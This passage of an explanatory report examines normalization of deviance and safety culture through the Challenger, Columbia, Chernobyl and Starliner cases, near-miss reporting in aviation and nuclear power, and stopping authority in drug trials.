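Her explanation is convincing for the years from 1981 to 1985 but weaker for the night before the launch, when the people who knew the joint best gave explicit advice and their managers withdrew it. This doesn't show that anyone expected the crew to die. The managers had begun to ask for proof that the launch was dangerous instead of proof that it was safe, and nobody could prove danger at a temperature at which no shuttle had flown.

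### Foam

NASA redesigned the joint and flew again in 1988. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing. The wing failed during re-entry on 1 February, and seven more astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the earlier history had repeated itself with a different part. The design rules forbade the tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but it had shed foam on at least 65 of the 79 flights for which the Board had usable pictures. Because the shuttles kept returning, NASA came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece struck a booster. Managers chose not to class this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have forced them to deal with it, and two more shuttles launched, the second of which was Columbia. While it was in orbit, engineers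 asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the requests. The Board remarked that the engineers had to prove the situation unsafe, reversing the usual requirement to prove it safe.

Vaughan testified to the Board, which adopted much of her analysis and used it to recommend a change in NASA's structure. An independent technical authority would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every waiver. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify separately that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint. NASA has had difficulty maintaining the arrangement, and in February 2026 its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel still listed technical authority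 among the agency's biggest challenges.

### A test outside its own limits

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986 happened during a test. The plant's staff wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after they cut off its steam could power the cooling pumps for the better part of a minute, until the diesel generators took over. Earlier attempts had failed. The test plan called for the reactor to run at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat. A grid controller who needed the electricity delayed the test by about nine hours, and during the night shift the power fell to about 30 megawatts. The operators could raise it only to 200 megawatts, but they began the test anyway. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and destroyed the reactor.

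In 1986 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, put most of the blame for the Chernobyl accident on operators who had broken the rules. Its report, INSAG-1, relied on what Soviet experts had told a conference in Vienna. INSAG-7 (1992), which drew on fuller information, moved much of the blame to the reactor's design. In this type of reactor, more steam in the core increased power, and control rods entering from the top could briefly increase power at the bottom. Staff at another plant had observed the control rod effect in 1983, and the designers knew of it but had not corrected it. INSAG-7 also withdrew some of the charges against the operators. For example, no operating rule had forbidden running below 700 megawatts, though the test plan had specified that level.

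INSAG-7 still faulted the operators, who had left too few control rods in the core and taken the reactor into a state that no procedure covered and no independent safety body had examined. The planners had treated the exercise as an electrical test, so nobody properly reviewed its nuclear safety. Normalization of deviance explains little of what the operators did, because they departed from the plan in a single night. It better describes the designers, who tolerated a known defect in the shutdown system for years. The ability to stop a trial is usually its last safeguard, but at Chernobyl the attempt to shut down the reactor set off the explosion.

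### Starliner, and what to call a near disaster

In 2014 NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX each to build a craft to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing tested its craft, Starliner, in stages, flying it without a crew in December 2019 and May 2022, then with the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams in June 2024. Thrusters failed on all three flights (NASASpaceflight, 2026). Ten failed on the first, after a clock error made the craft fire them too much, and three on the second. On the third, five failed during the approach to the station, and Starliner could no longer move forward. Controllers recovered four, and it docked. NASA later brought Starliner home empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, about nine months into a trip planned for two weeks at most.

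NASA appointed an independent team to investigate and published its report in February 2026. Tests before the first flight had already indicated that the thrusters might get hotter than their approved range. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without settling that question, and the investigators thought this decision mischaracterised how severe the risk was. In the sequence Vaughan described, an anomaly at least had to be explained before the next flight. But NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote to staff that the inquiries into the uncrewed flights had often ended at the immediate cause, with a fix, or with the event accepted as an unexplained anomaly.

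The investigators named three root causes, none of them purely technical: NASA had supervised Boeing too lightly to understand Starliner, Boeing's systems engineering had let the thrusters run outside their approved range, and the programme had accepted extra risk to get two working suppliers. Witnesses commonly believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, a launch was supposedly less than six months away.

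Several of the 66 people the investigators interviewed described shouting in the meetings about whether the astronauts should return on Starliner. Some felt that NASA had to show the craft was unsafe when Boeing should have had to show it was safe, the same reversal as in 1986 and 2003. The investigators wrote, in a passage highlighted by the management scholar Roberto (2026), that leaders had conveyed "a posture of risk acceptance", which divided the joint team and eroded trust.

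Light supervision can't be the whole explanation, because SpaceX worked under the same programme and has completed 12 crewed missions. Behind the Black's *NASA on Starliner too much freedom caused the failure* objects to the report's call for tighter control of contractors. Despite the shouting, the dissenters also got their way on the most important decision, and the spacecraft returned empty. Another thruster failed on that flight, in the crew module, and losing one more in the same axis would have killed anyone aboard.

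NASA also took a long time to classify the event. Its rules define a Type A mishap, the most serious class, as one that costs $2 million or more, destroys a crewed craft, or involves an unexpected departure from controlled flight. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reported that the crewed test exceeded the cost threshold about a hundredfold. Yet NASA at first declared no mishap, and the programme investigated itself. Isaacman said that concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced the decision, according to Wall's *We almost did have a really terrible day* (2026).

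The agency's inspector general also found a more mundane cause, ambiguous rules on reporting mishaps, and reported that NASA took 21 months to reach a classification (NASA OIG, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*). Both explanations can be true, because people can interpret an ambiguous rule in the way that suits them.

According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the safety panel found that NASA and Boeing staff were unsure during the flight who had authority to decide and who owned the risk, because no mishap had been declared. Isaacman warned against reading too much into the mishap class, which also covers a NASA aircraft's recent wheels-up landing in which nobody was hurt. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* reported that NASA had agreed to clarify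 its rules. In June 2026 the next Starliner flight, which was to be uncrewed, still had no firm date and was possibly a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

### Why a lucky escape feels like a success

The astronauts reached the station, so people could count the flight as a success with some thruster trouble. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people judge lucky escapes this way. Students, NASA employees and contractors read about the manager of a space mission and rated the manager's performance. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into a problem that only luck kept from destroying it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one,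 and both well above the one who failed.

In a second set of experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to choose between driving on in dangerous conditions and waiting. Everyone saw the same data on how often the rover's wheels failed. Dillon and Tinsley's supplementary material shows that only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People who knew of the near misses were more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and attribute the bolder choices to a lower feeling of risk.

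It can be reasonable to lower a risk estimate somewhat after a safe outcome. Suppose a team thinks that a storm wrecks the rover either 10 per cent or 40 per cent of the time, and considers the two equally likely, so its estimate is the average, 25 per cent. One safe passage raises the probability of the lower figure from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6. The new estimate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22 per cent, a drop of three percentage points. If the rover comes through with bent wheels, the estimate may have to go up. A team that already knew the true rate should not lower its estimate at all after a safe passage.

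Decisions about a simulated rover put no astronauts at risk, and reading a paragraph on a screen is a weak substitute for experiencing years of safe landings. There is some evidence from real decisions, however. Field data from 1978, cited by Heinrich, Seifert and Then, showed that people whom a flood spared by luck were more willing to let their flood insurance lapse. The effect also depends on how people see the near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), which studied hurricanes and an oil rig in a storm's path, found that people became complacent when a near miss looked like a disaster avoided, and more careful when it looked like a disaster that almost happened. The same hour of Starliner's flight can be described as recovering four thrusters and docking, or as losing control beside the station with two people aboard,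 and the second description is much more likely to stop the next flight.

### What culture can change

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that better habits could not prevent every accident. Some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and so tightly linked that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. He thought accidents in such systems were inevitable, and that extra safety devices could make them worse by adding more parts that interact. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power. Chernobyl's shutdown rods fit his theory well, but Challenger does not, as he acknowledged, because it failed at one weak joint after years of warnings.

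From the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They found that staff actively looked for small errors and trained constantly, and that in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most, whatever their rank. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck could stop a landing. The weakness of this research on high-reliability organisations is that it selected organisations that were already successful. A visitor to NASA in 1985, the year before the Challenger disaster, would have seen elaborate reviews, dedicated engineers and an unbroken record of bringing crews home. The crews and controllers they studied also repeated familiar operations thousands of times, while a staged test is by definition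 new.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls, some caused by the safety systems themselves, and military units that had reasons to play them down. Although the absence of any accidental detonation might have suggested high reliability, he judged that Perrow's theory explained the evidence better.

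Ron Westrum, another sociologist, asked a narrower question, which was what happens to information in an organisation. He described three types of culture.

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who bring bad news | Get punished | Get ignored | Learn to bring more |
| Responsibility | People avoid it | Each department guards its own | People share it |
| After a failure | Leaders find a scapegoat | Officials apply the rules | The organisation investigates |

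Marshall in the late 1970s looks bureaucratic on this scale. In January 1978 John Miller, who headed its solid rocket motor branch, sent his superior a memo warning that hot gas leaks at the joint could lead to catastrophic failure. After getting no reply, he sent a second memo a year later, and the Commission found no answer to that either. The typology is useful because a manager can act on it, by answering such memos and promoting the people who write them, or by setting up a confidential reporting system like aviation's. But one organisation can contain several of these cultures, and an investigator who already knows about the disaster can easily pick the worst.

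Culture affects how quickly news of an anomaly reaches someone with the power to stop the trial. It can't provide the knowledge the trial is meant to produce, and it does little to counter the pressure to keep to a schedule when people's careers depend on it. The Columbia Board proposed an independent authority to counter that pressure.

### Hindsight, and whether anyone can measure a safety culture

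All these accounts except Sagan's and the studies of reliable organisations start from a known disaster or close call, and knowing the outcome distorts judgement. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were told how it ended thought that outcome had been more likely than those who weren't told, and they didn't notice that knowing it had affected them. Someone who reads the O-ring memos after the explosion is prone to the same error.

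The number of other warnings strengthens this objection. According to the Columbia Board, by 2003 the shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure, along with that of any backup, could destroy it, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. Most never caused an accident. Engineers working on any new machine constantly find things they did not expect and reinterpret them, often correctly. If every reinterpretation counts as normalization of deviance, the term applies to ordinary engineering and has no predictive value.

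The objection can be answered using only what people wrote down before the outcome. A reviewer can check whether the event broke an existing limit, whether anyone tested the explanation, and whether the next results stayed within what the explanation predicted. The O-rings fail this check by the summer of 1985, because the design allowed no erosion and the measured damage was nearly double the predicted maximum. The foam fails it too, because the rule against debris stayed in force throughout. Anyone with access to an AI developer's records could apply the same check while the tests are still running.

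To get even earlier warning, many organisations survey their staff, asking for instance whether managers put safety ahead of the schedule. These surveys predict accidents weakly. Sharon Clarke (2006) pooled the available studies and found a correlation of about 0.22 between better scores and fewer accidents, so scores accounted for around 5 per cent of the variation in accidents. Part of that correlation may arise because accidents lower scores. Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) separated the studies by timing and found that injuries predicted an organisation's later scores better than scores predicted later injuries, presumably because workers who have seen a colleague hurt think less of their managers. Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) surveyed nearly every American nuclear plant and found that better scores went with better performance on several measures in the same year, but the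 links with later performance were less clear.

Most of this research counts ordinary injuries, because disasters are too rare to analyse statistically. But injuries and disasters can have different causes. A refinery can reduce injuries with handrails and gloves while leaving the instruments on its tanks unrepaired. In 2005, an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery. An independent panel led by James Baker found in 2007 that, before the explosion, BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was under control.

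Interviews can reveal more than a questionnaire, but only about the parts of an organisation they cover. After Starliner's first uncrewed flight, NASA announced that it would assess the safety culture at Boeing, from senior managers to technicians, before any crew flew. The investigators of the crewed flight later found much of the trouble in NASA's own programme office.

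## How did aviation and nuclear power learn to report near misses?

The American aviation and nuclear power industries each built a reporting system after a disaster that another crew had narrowly escaped. In both cases, that crew had told someone, but the warning never reached the crew that needed it.

### Two flights into Dulles

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before it was safe to do so, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The aircraft hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place at night and just missed the mountain. They discovered this after landing and reported it to United's new safety programme, which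 sent a notice to the airline's pilots, according to Aviation Safety. NASA says the FAA also heard about it, but there was no accepted way to warn other airlines quickly.

*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) notes that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, recommended a national system for reporting incidents. In aviation, an incident is any safety event short of an accident, including a near miss. The FAA started such a system in the spring of 1975. On its first form, the agency promised to take no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days, but crews mostly stayed silent. Aero Crew News' *NASA's ASRS* compares reporting to the FAA with confessing a crime to the police.

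In August 1975 the FAA agreed to pay NASA to run the system instead. NASA understood aviation and had no power over anyone's licence. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA had run its own version for less than a year, which is a short trial, but the episode suggests that a promise of leniency does little to encourage reporting when it comes from the agency that also punishes.

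### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot misreads a clearance and descends 600 feet too low before a colleague notices. The pilot fills in a NASA form, which has a strip for a name and contact details. An analyst checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it, with the name attached, to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it, also with the name, to the NTSB and the FAA. If it describes neither, the analyst may contact the pilot for details. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached this confidentiality under NASA's management.

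If a report points to a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can deal with it, but it can't order anyone to act. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, 13 of them about airports. It also publishes a selection of the reports in a searchable database and a newsletter.

The pilot's protection from penalty is narrower than its reputation. The FAA may not use the report itself against the pilot, but it can learn of the descent from radar and open a case. It may then find that the pilot broke the rules. It will waive a fine or a suspension only if:

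- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the day when he or she knew or should have known of it.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof of having filed a report. A pilot who makes the same mistake two years after being found in violation can report it again, but gets no second waiver. Air traffic controllers have a separate scheme.

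### The airlines' programmes, and investigation without blame

Once NASA has removed the names, an airline cannot retrain the crew or ask them what else went wrong that day. The airlines therefore added programmes that examine events more directly. Aviation Week's *And the Grandparent of Safety Reporting Systems* traces two of them back to ASRS. In an Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report to a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union, who agree on a remedy such as extra training. The committee rejects reports of crimes, drug or alcohol use, falsification and deliberate disregard for safety. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance, analysts study data from the aircraft's recorders. For example, software flags a landing approach that was too fast, whether or not the pilot reports it. By 2007 the FAA's enforcement handbook (FAA, 2007) covered both programmes,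 along with another under which companies disclose their own violations.

A similar separation applies to accident investigators. Under the international aviation convention, investigations exist only to prevent further accidents, and investigators may not assign blame or liability. In the United States, the NTSB became fully independent of the transport department in 1975. It can't fine anyone or change a rule, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Its recommendations still have influence because it publishes them and the department must respond within 90 days.

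Cause and fault are hard to separate, however. The NTSB's members split over Flight 514. The majority named the crew's decision to descend as the main cause, while the dissenters gave more weight to the controllers' role. The FAA did not need to settle that dispute to fix the problem. It made clear who was responsible for altitude after such a clearance. Prosecutors can also reach their own conclusions about fault. A French court convicted Continental Airlines in 2010 over the 2000 Concorde crash, but an appeal court overturned the verdict.

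### The valve at Davis-Besse

Nuclear power had a near miss similar to the United flight. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor. Pressure was falling, but the instruments showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, so the operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and after about twenty minutes someone recognised the problem and closed a second valve. The plant suffered no serious damage.

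Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, sent engineers to investigate. One of them, Bert Dunn, wrote in February 1978 that at full power the same mistake could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He wanted the company to send all its customers new instructions for operators. His proposal got stuck between two departments.

On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor was by the same maker and was running at nearly full power. The operators interpreted the rising water level in the same way and restricted the flow of emergency water for hours, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and studies have found no clear effect on public health.

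The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that an earlier incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had foreshadowed the accident. It also found that the reactor's designer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had both disregarded earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions. Three Mile Island's owner later sued the NRC for $4 billion for failing to pass on news of the Ohio incident, according to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*. An appeal court rejected the suit because the law shields a regulator's discretionary decisions.

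### An inspectorate that the industry owns

Within nine months of the accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of events from every American plant, works out which ones matter elsewhere, and tells the other plants what to change. It could have passed on a warning like Dunn's memo. About every two years, a team that includes staff on loan from other utilities spends some two weeks at each plant, watching people work and checking, among other things, whether the plant has acted on INPO's recommendations.

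INPO has no legal powers, but *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how it gets utilities to comply. INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5, and once a year its president shows the grades to a room full of utility chief executives. A poor grade embarrasses an executive in front of the people whose opinions they value most. The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and bases premiums partly on the grades, so a poor grade also costs money. The book's title refers to the executives' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

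Peer pressure can be slow. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and closed the plant. INPO then wrote to the company's board condemning its management, and the top executives left. Rees concluded that peer pressure worked partly because the NRC had the power to shut a reactor down.

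### One hour, four hours, eight hours, sixty days

The NRC rewrote its reporting rules in 1983. The deadlines below come from two sections of the Code of Federal Regulations as they stood in July 2026, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72) and *Licensee event report system* (10 CFR 50.73).

| Deadline | What the operator must report, with examples |
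|---|---|
| 1 hour | The operator declares an emergency, or departs from the plant's operating limits under a special power to do so |
| 4 hours | A running reactor shuts itself down unexpectedly, or the operator plans a news release about a safety event |
| 8 hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded, or a fault could have stopped a safety system from doing its job |
| 60 days | The operator sends a written report on most events of these kinds, and on some others |

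The words "could have" extend compulsory reporting to near misses. If engineers find that neither of two backup generators would have started, they must telephone the NRC within eight hours, even though no accident has occurred. If only one of the two was faulty, this clause does not apply. Operators also need not report a safety system that starts as a planned part of a test, but they must report one that starts unexpectedly.

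During an event, the operator must keep the NRC informed, including about any plant behaviour it does not understand. The written report that follows must give the cause of each failure or human error, if known, what else could have done the failed equipment's job, what the operator will change, and any similar events at the same plant. The report must be clear enough for someone from another plant to follow, and the NRC publishes it with the plant's name.

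Operators have long complained that the rules also catch trivia. The NRC's *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000) removed the requirement to report some events with little safety significance. In 2018 the industry's trade association asked the agency to stop requiring immediate notification of anything short of an emergency. NRC staff proposed dropping it only for events that need no prompt action or that the agency can track in other ways. According to the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), the agency made this proposal part of a larger reform and planned to publish the final rule on 23 November 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) reported that the agency had also approved a new inspection programme that would reduce direct inspection by 38 per cent, which its chairman said reflected the industry's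 good record. Fewer trivial reports may well help the staff who receive them. But plants achieved that record under the old level of scrutiny, so it is weak evidence of how they will perform with less.

The phrase "safety culture" entered the field from abroad. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers used it in their first report on Chernobyl, in 1986. In 1991 they defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that give safety problems the attention their importance deserves. The agency made safety culture a standard for the whole industry. Under that standard, the willingness to report a problem mattered as much as the quality of the pipes, though it is much harder to inspect.

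### Why a rising count can be good news

Until 2001 Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment for reporting their own mistakes, and they filed about 15 reports a year. Denmark then made reports confidential and exempted the people who filed them from penalties. Controllers filed more than 900 in the first year, according to Peter Nørbjerg's account of the scheme. The increase was too large to be explained by a change in safety alone.

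The number of near-miss reports depends on how many near misses happen and what share of them people notice and report. If an airline has 1,000 near misses in a year and staff report 5 per cent of them, it gets 50 reports. If it has 800 the next year and staff report 10 per cent, it gets 80. Reports have risen by 60 per cent even though near misses have fallen by 20 per cent.

ASRS received about 3,000 reports a year at first and 32,000 a year by 1997, and it now generally gets more than 10,000 a month. Some of this growth comes from online forms and from airlines that forward their internal reports. The mix of reports is also skewed, because the ten-day waiver gives pilots who think radar has caught a mistake a reason to report it. Report counts can show that a problem exists and give a rough minimum for how often it happens, but they can't show that one airline is safer than another.

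Calculating a rate requires recording events whether or not anyone chooses to report them. Flight recorders do this for whatever they measure. Counts of unexpected reactor shutdowns are also nearly complete, because a power station can't easily hide that it has stopped producing power.

### Does reporting prevent accidents?

American airlines have become far safer since 1976, and NASA credits ASRS reports with contributing to several changes, such as the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical stages of flight. But NASA also calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Around the time of the Flight 514 crash, the FAA ordered airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Better training and navigation also guard against such crashes, and nobody has run a trial in which some airlines had a reporting system and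 others did not.

It is also hard to tell what caused the improvement in nuclear power. A typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly several times a year around 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s, but INPO, stricter regulation and better equipment all arrived in the same period.

Hospitals copied aviation's model, and there are enough of them to compare. Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) found that staff at English hospitals with more incident reports rated the reporting culture more highly, but that these hospitals did not have lower death rates. Death rates also depend on how ill the patients are, so this is weak evidence against reporting. The staff ratings do support reading a high count as a sign of openness. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed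 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people.

Two failures show the limits of reporting more clearly. Every reporting rule described above was already in force in 2002, when workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve, found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Only the steel lining, less than a centimetre thick, still held back the cooling water. Rust had been clogging air filters for years, and staff had kept changing them. The operator had also given the NRC false information about its inspections, and the NRC had let it postpone a closer inspection.

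On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found in existing data that, on 15,214 occasions in a little over three years, a helicopter and a commercial aircraft there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 cases they had been within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Unlike the 1974 warning, which had no way to reach the people who needed it, these warnings had arrived, but nobody had moved the helicopter route.

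Near-miss reports uncover hazards that nobody would otherwise have known about, and there is a strong argument that fixing those hazards prevents accidents. The size of the benefit is unknown, but it is probably close to zero where nobody is responsible for acting on the reports.

### Candour or disclosure

NASA and INPO keep the names secret because they think people would otherwise stop reporting, and the Danish figures support that view. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 1992, when a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, demanded reports on plant events that INPO had given to the NRC. The court let the NRC withhold them, partly on the grounds that companies would stop volunteering information if the government published it.

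But secrecy can also protect a company's reputation. In the early 2000s NASA conducted more than 20,000 interviews with randomly sampled pilots about how often they had seen events such as near collisions and bird strikes. The survey could have produced event rates, which voluntary reports cannot. When the Associated Press asked for the results, NASA refused, saying they might damage public confidence in the airlines and the airlines' business. Congress objected, and NASA released an edited version at the end of 2007. The release allowed reviewers to examine the figures, and they disagreed about how far to trust them.

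Both industries have settled for running several channels side by side.

| Channel | Who reports | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone, voluntarily | NASA | Selected reports without names |
| Airline action programmes | Employees, voluntarily | Airline, FAA and usually the union | Almost nothing |
| NTSB notification | The aircraft's operator, by law | NTSB | The investigation, with the airline's name |
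| NRC event report | The plant's operator, by law | NRC | The report, with the plant's name |
| INPO | Member utilities | INPO | Almost nothing |

According to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*, British and European airlines must report many events short of an accident. In the United States, voluntary reports to ASRS partly fill this gap in mandatory reporting.

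Secrecy is much easier to justify for individuals than for companies. Other pilots can learn from a misread clearance without knowing who misread it. But people who live beside a reactor have an interest in knowing whether it has a grade of 4, and INPO does not tell them. INPO can reply that managers would prepare for a published grade the way students prepare for an exam, and that the NRC's public reports already cover the serious events. That reply depends on the quality of the public reports, which is a reason to be careful about cutting them back.

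### What another industry would need

Much of this depended on conditions that an outsider can check for elsewhere:

- The people who receive voluntary reports cannot punish the reporter, and have kept their promise of secrecy long enough for others to believe it.
- Everyone knows in advance what the protection covers, and it excludes crime and recklessness.
- Experts read the reports and can go back to the reporter with questions.
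- Warnings reach competitors, and someone checks whether they acted.
- The law separately requires companies to report serious events, including specified near misses, and the public can read the results.
- Companies believe that a rival's accident would hurt them too.
- A regulator can stop an operator that ignores its peers.

Anonymity also depends on the size of the industry. Removing a pilot's name from a report conceals who wrote it because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. In an industry with five companies, readers could often guess the source from the technical details.

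The oil industry shows how hard the model is to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a vast oil spill, a presidential commission recommended an institute like INPO for offshore drilling. It warned that oil companies competed and guarded their technology, while the utilities of 1979 mostly sold electricity in separate territories and had little to lose by sharing information. The commission also wanted the institute kept apart from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying body, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside that body in 2011.

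## Who decides whether a drug, vehicle or rocket trial may continue?

A warning is useful only if someone who receives it can stop the activity. American rules give that power to different people in drug trials, driverless car programmes and rocket launches.

| | Drug trial | Driverless cars in California | Commercial rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who opens the gate | An ethics board approves each trial; before the first, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to object | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants a permit for each stage | The FAA grants a licence |
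| Who can stop the trial | The company, the ethics board or the FDA | The company or the DMV | The company or the FAA |
| Who may restart it after an official stop | The body that stopped it | The DMV | The FAA |

### From twenty volunteers to several thousand

Before a company first gives a new drug to people, it sends the FDA its animal results and its plan for the trial. If the FDA raises no objection within 30 days, the company may begin. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and shows what doses they can tolerate. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take the drug while doctors look for side effects and signs that it works. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. The FDA then decides whether the company may sell it.

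The 30-day wait applies only at the start. To move from one phase to the next, the company files the new plan with the FDA and gets an ethics board's approval. The FDA can halt a trial at any time with an order called a clinical hold, and the company may not resume until the agency agrees.

An American ethics board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The board judges whether the risks are reasonable for what the trial may achieve and whether volunteers will get honest information. It reviews the trial at least once a year and can suspend it. Some boards are businesses paid by the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial). In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, sent three commercial boards a plan to test a fictitious surgical gel. Two rejected it and one approved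 it. A sponsor that can choose its board may therefore be able to find a lenient one.

### Eight men, ten minutes apart

On 13 March 2006, staff of a contract research company at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave eight healthy men either a placebo or the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulated the immune system. Its maker, the German firm TeGenero, hoped the drug would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. The British medicines regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial. The dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated.

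Staff started a new infusion about every ten minutes, so the eighth man began roughly 70 minutes after the first. Six of the eight men received the drug, and all fell ill within 90 minutes of their dose. By the next morning their organs were failing. They survived after intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

The regulator found no fault in how the drug was made or in the dose staff gave. The trial had followed its approved plan, but the plan did not leave enough time between doses for a reaction to appear. If staff had watched the first man for a day before dosing the next, they would probably have injured one person instead of six, even without knowing more about the drug.

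A government expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended leaving an interval between dosing one volunteer and the next. It also recommended basing the first dose of a risky new drug on the smallest amount expected to have any effect in humans, as well as on what animals could survive. By later estimates, the London dose was enough to occupy about 90 per cent of the antibody's target receptors. A lower dose would have made the reaction milder, and a delay would have meant that fewer people suffered it. European guidance has advised both precautions since 2007, and trials now commonly begin each new dose with one or two people.

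Staggering doses helps only if harm appears before the next person's turn. In January 2016, volunteers in Rennes, France, were taking an experimental painkiller every day. More than eighty people had taken it earlier, in smaller amounts or for a shorter time, without serious harm. On the evening of the fifth day at a higher dose, one man went to hospital. Staff gave the others in his group another dose the next morning. The man died, and several of the others became ill. French inspectors faulted the test centre for continuing without checking on his condition, for not telling the other volunteers, who might have refused the next dose, and for reporting the case to the authorities too late.

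### Results that the sponsor may not see

In many large drug trials, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor don't know who is taking the drug and who is taking the placebo. A sponsor that saw early results might alter the trial to suit them, and doctors who heard that the drug looked promising might stop enrolling patients because they could be given the placebo.

But someone has to be able to notice if patients on the drug are dying, so a trial may have a data monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians independent of the sponsor. At set intervals, the board sees the results separated by treatment and can recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. It often follows statistical stopping rules agreed in advance, which a later section explains.

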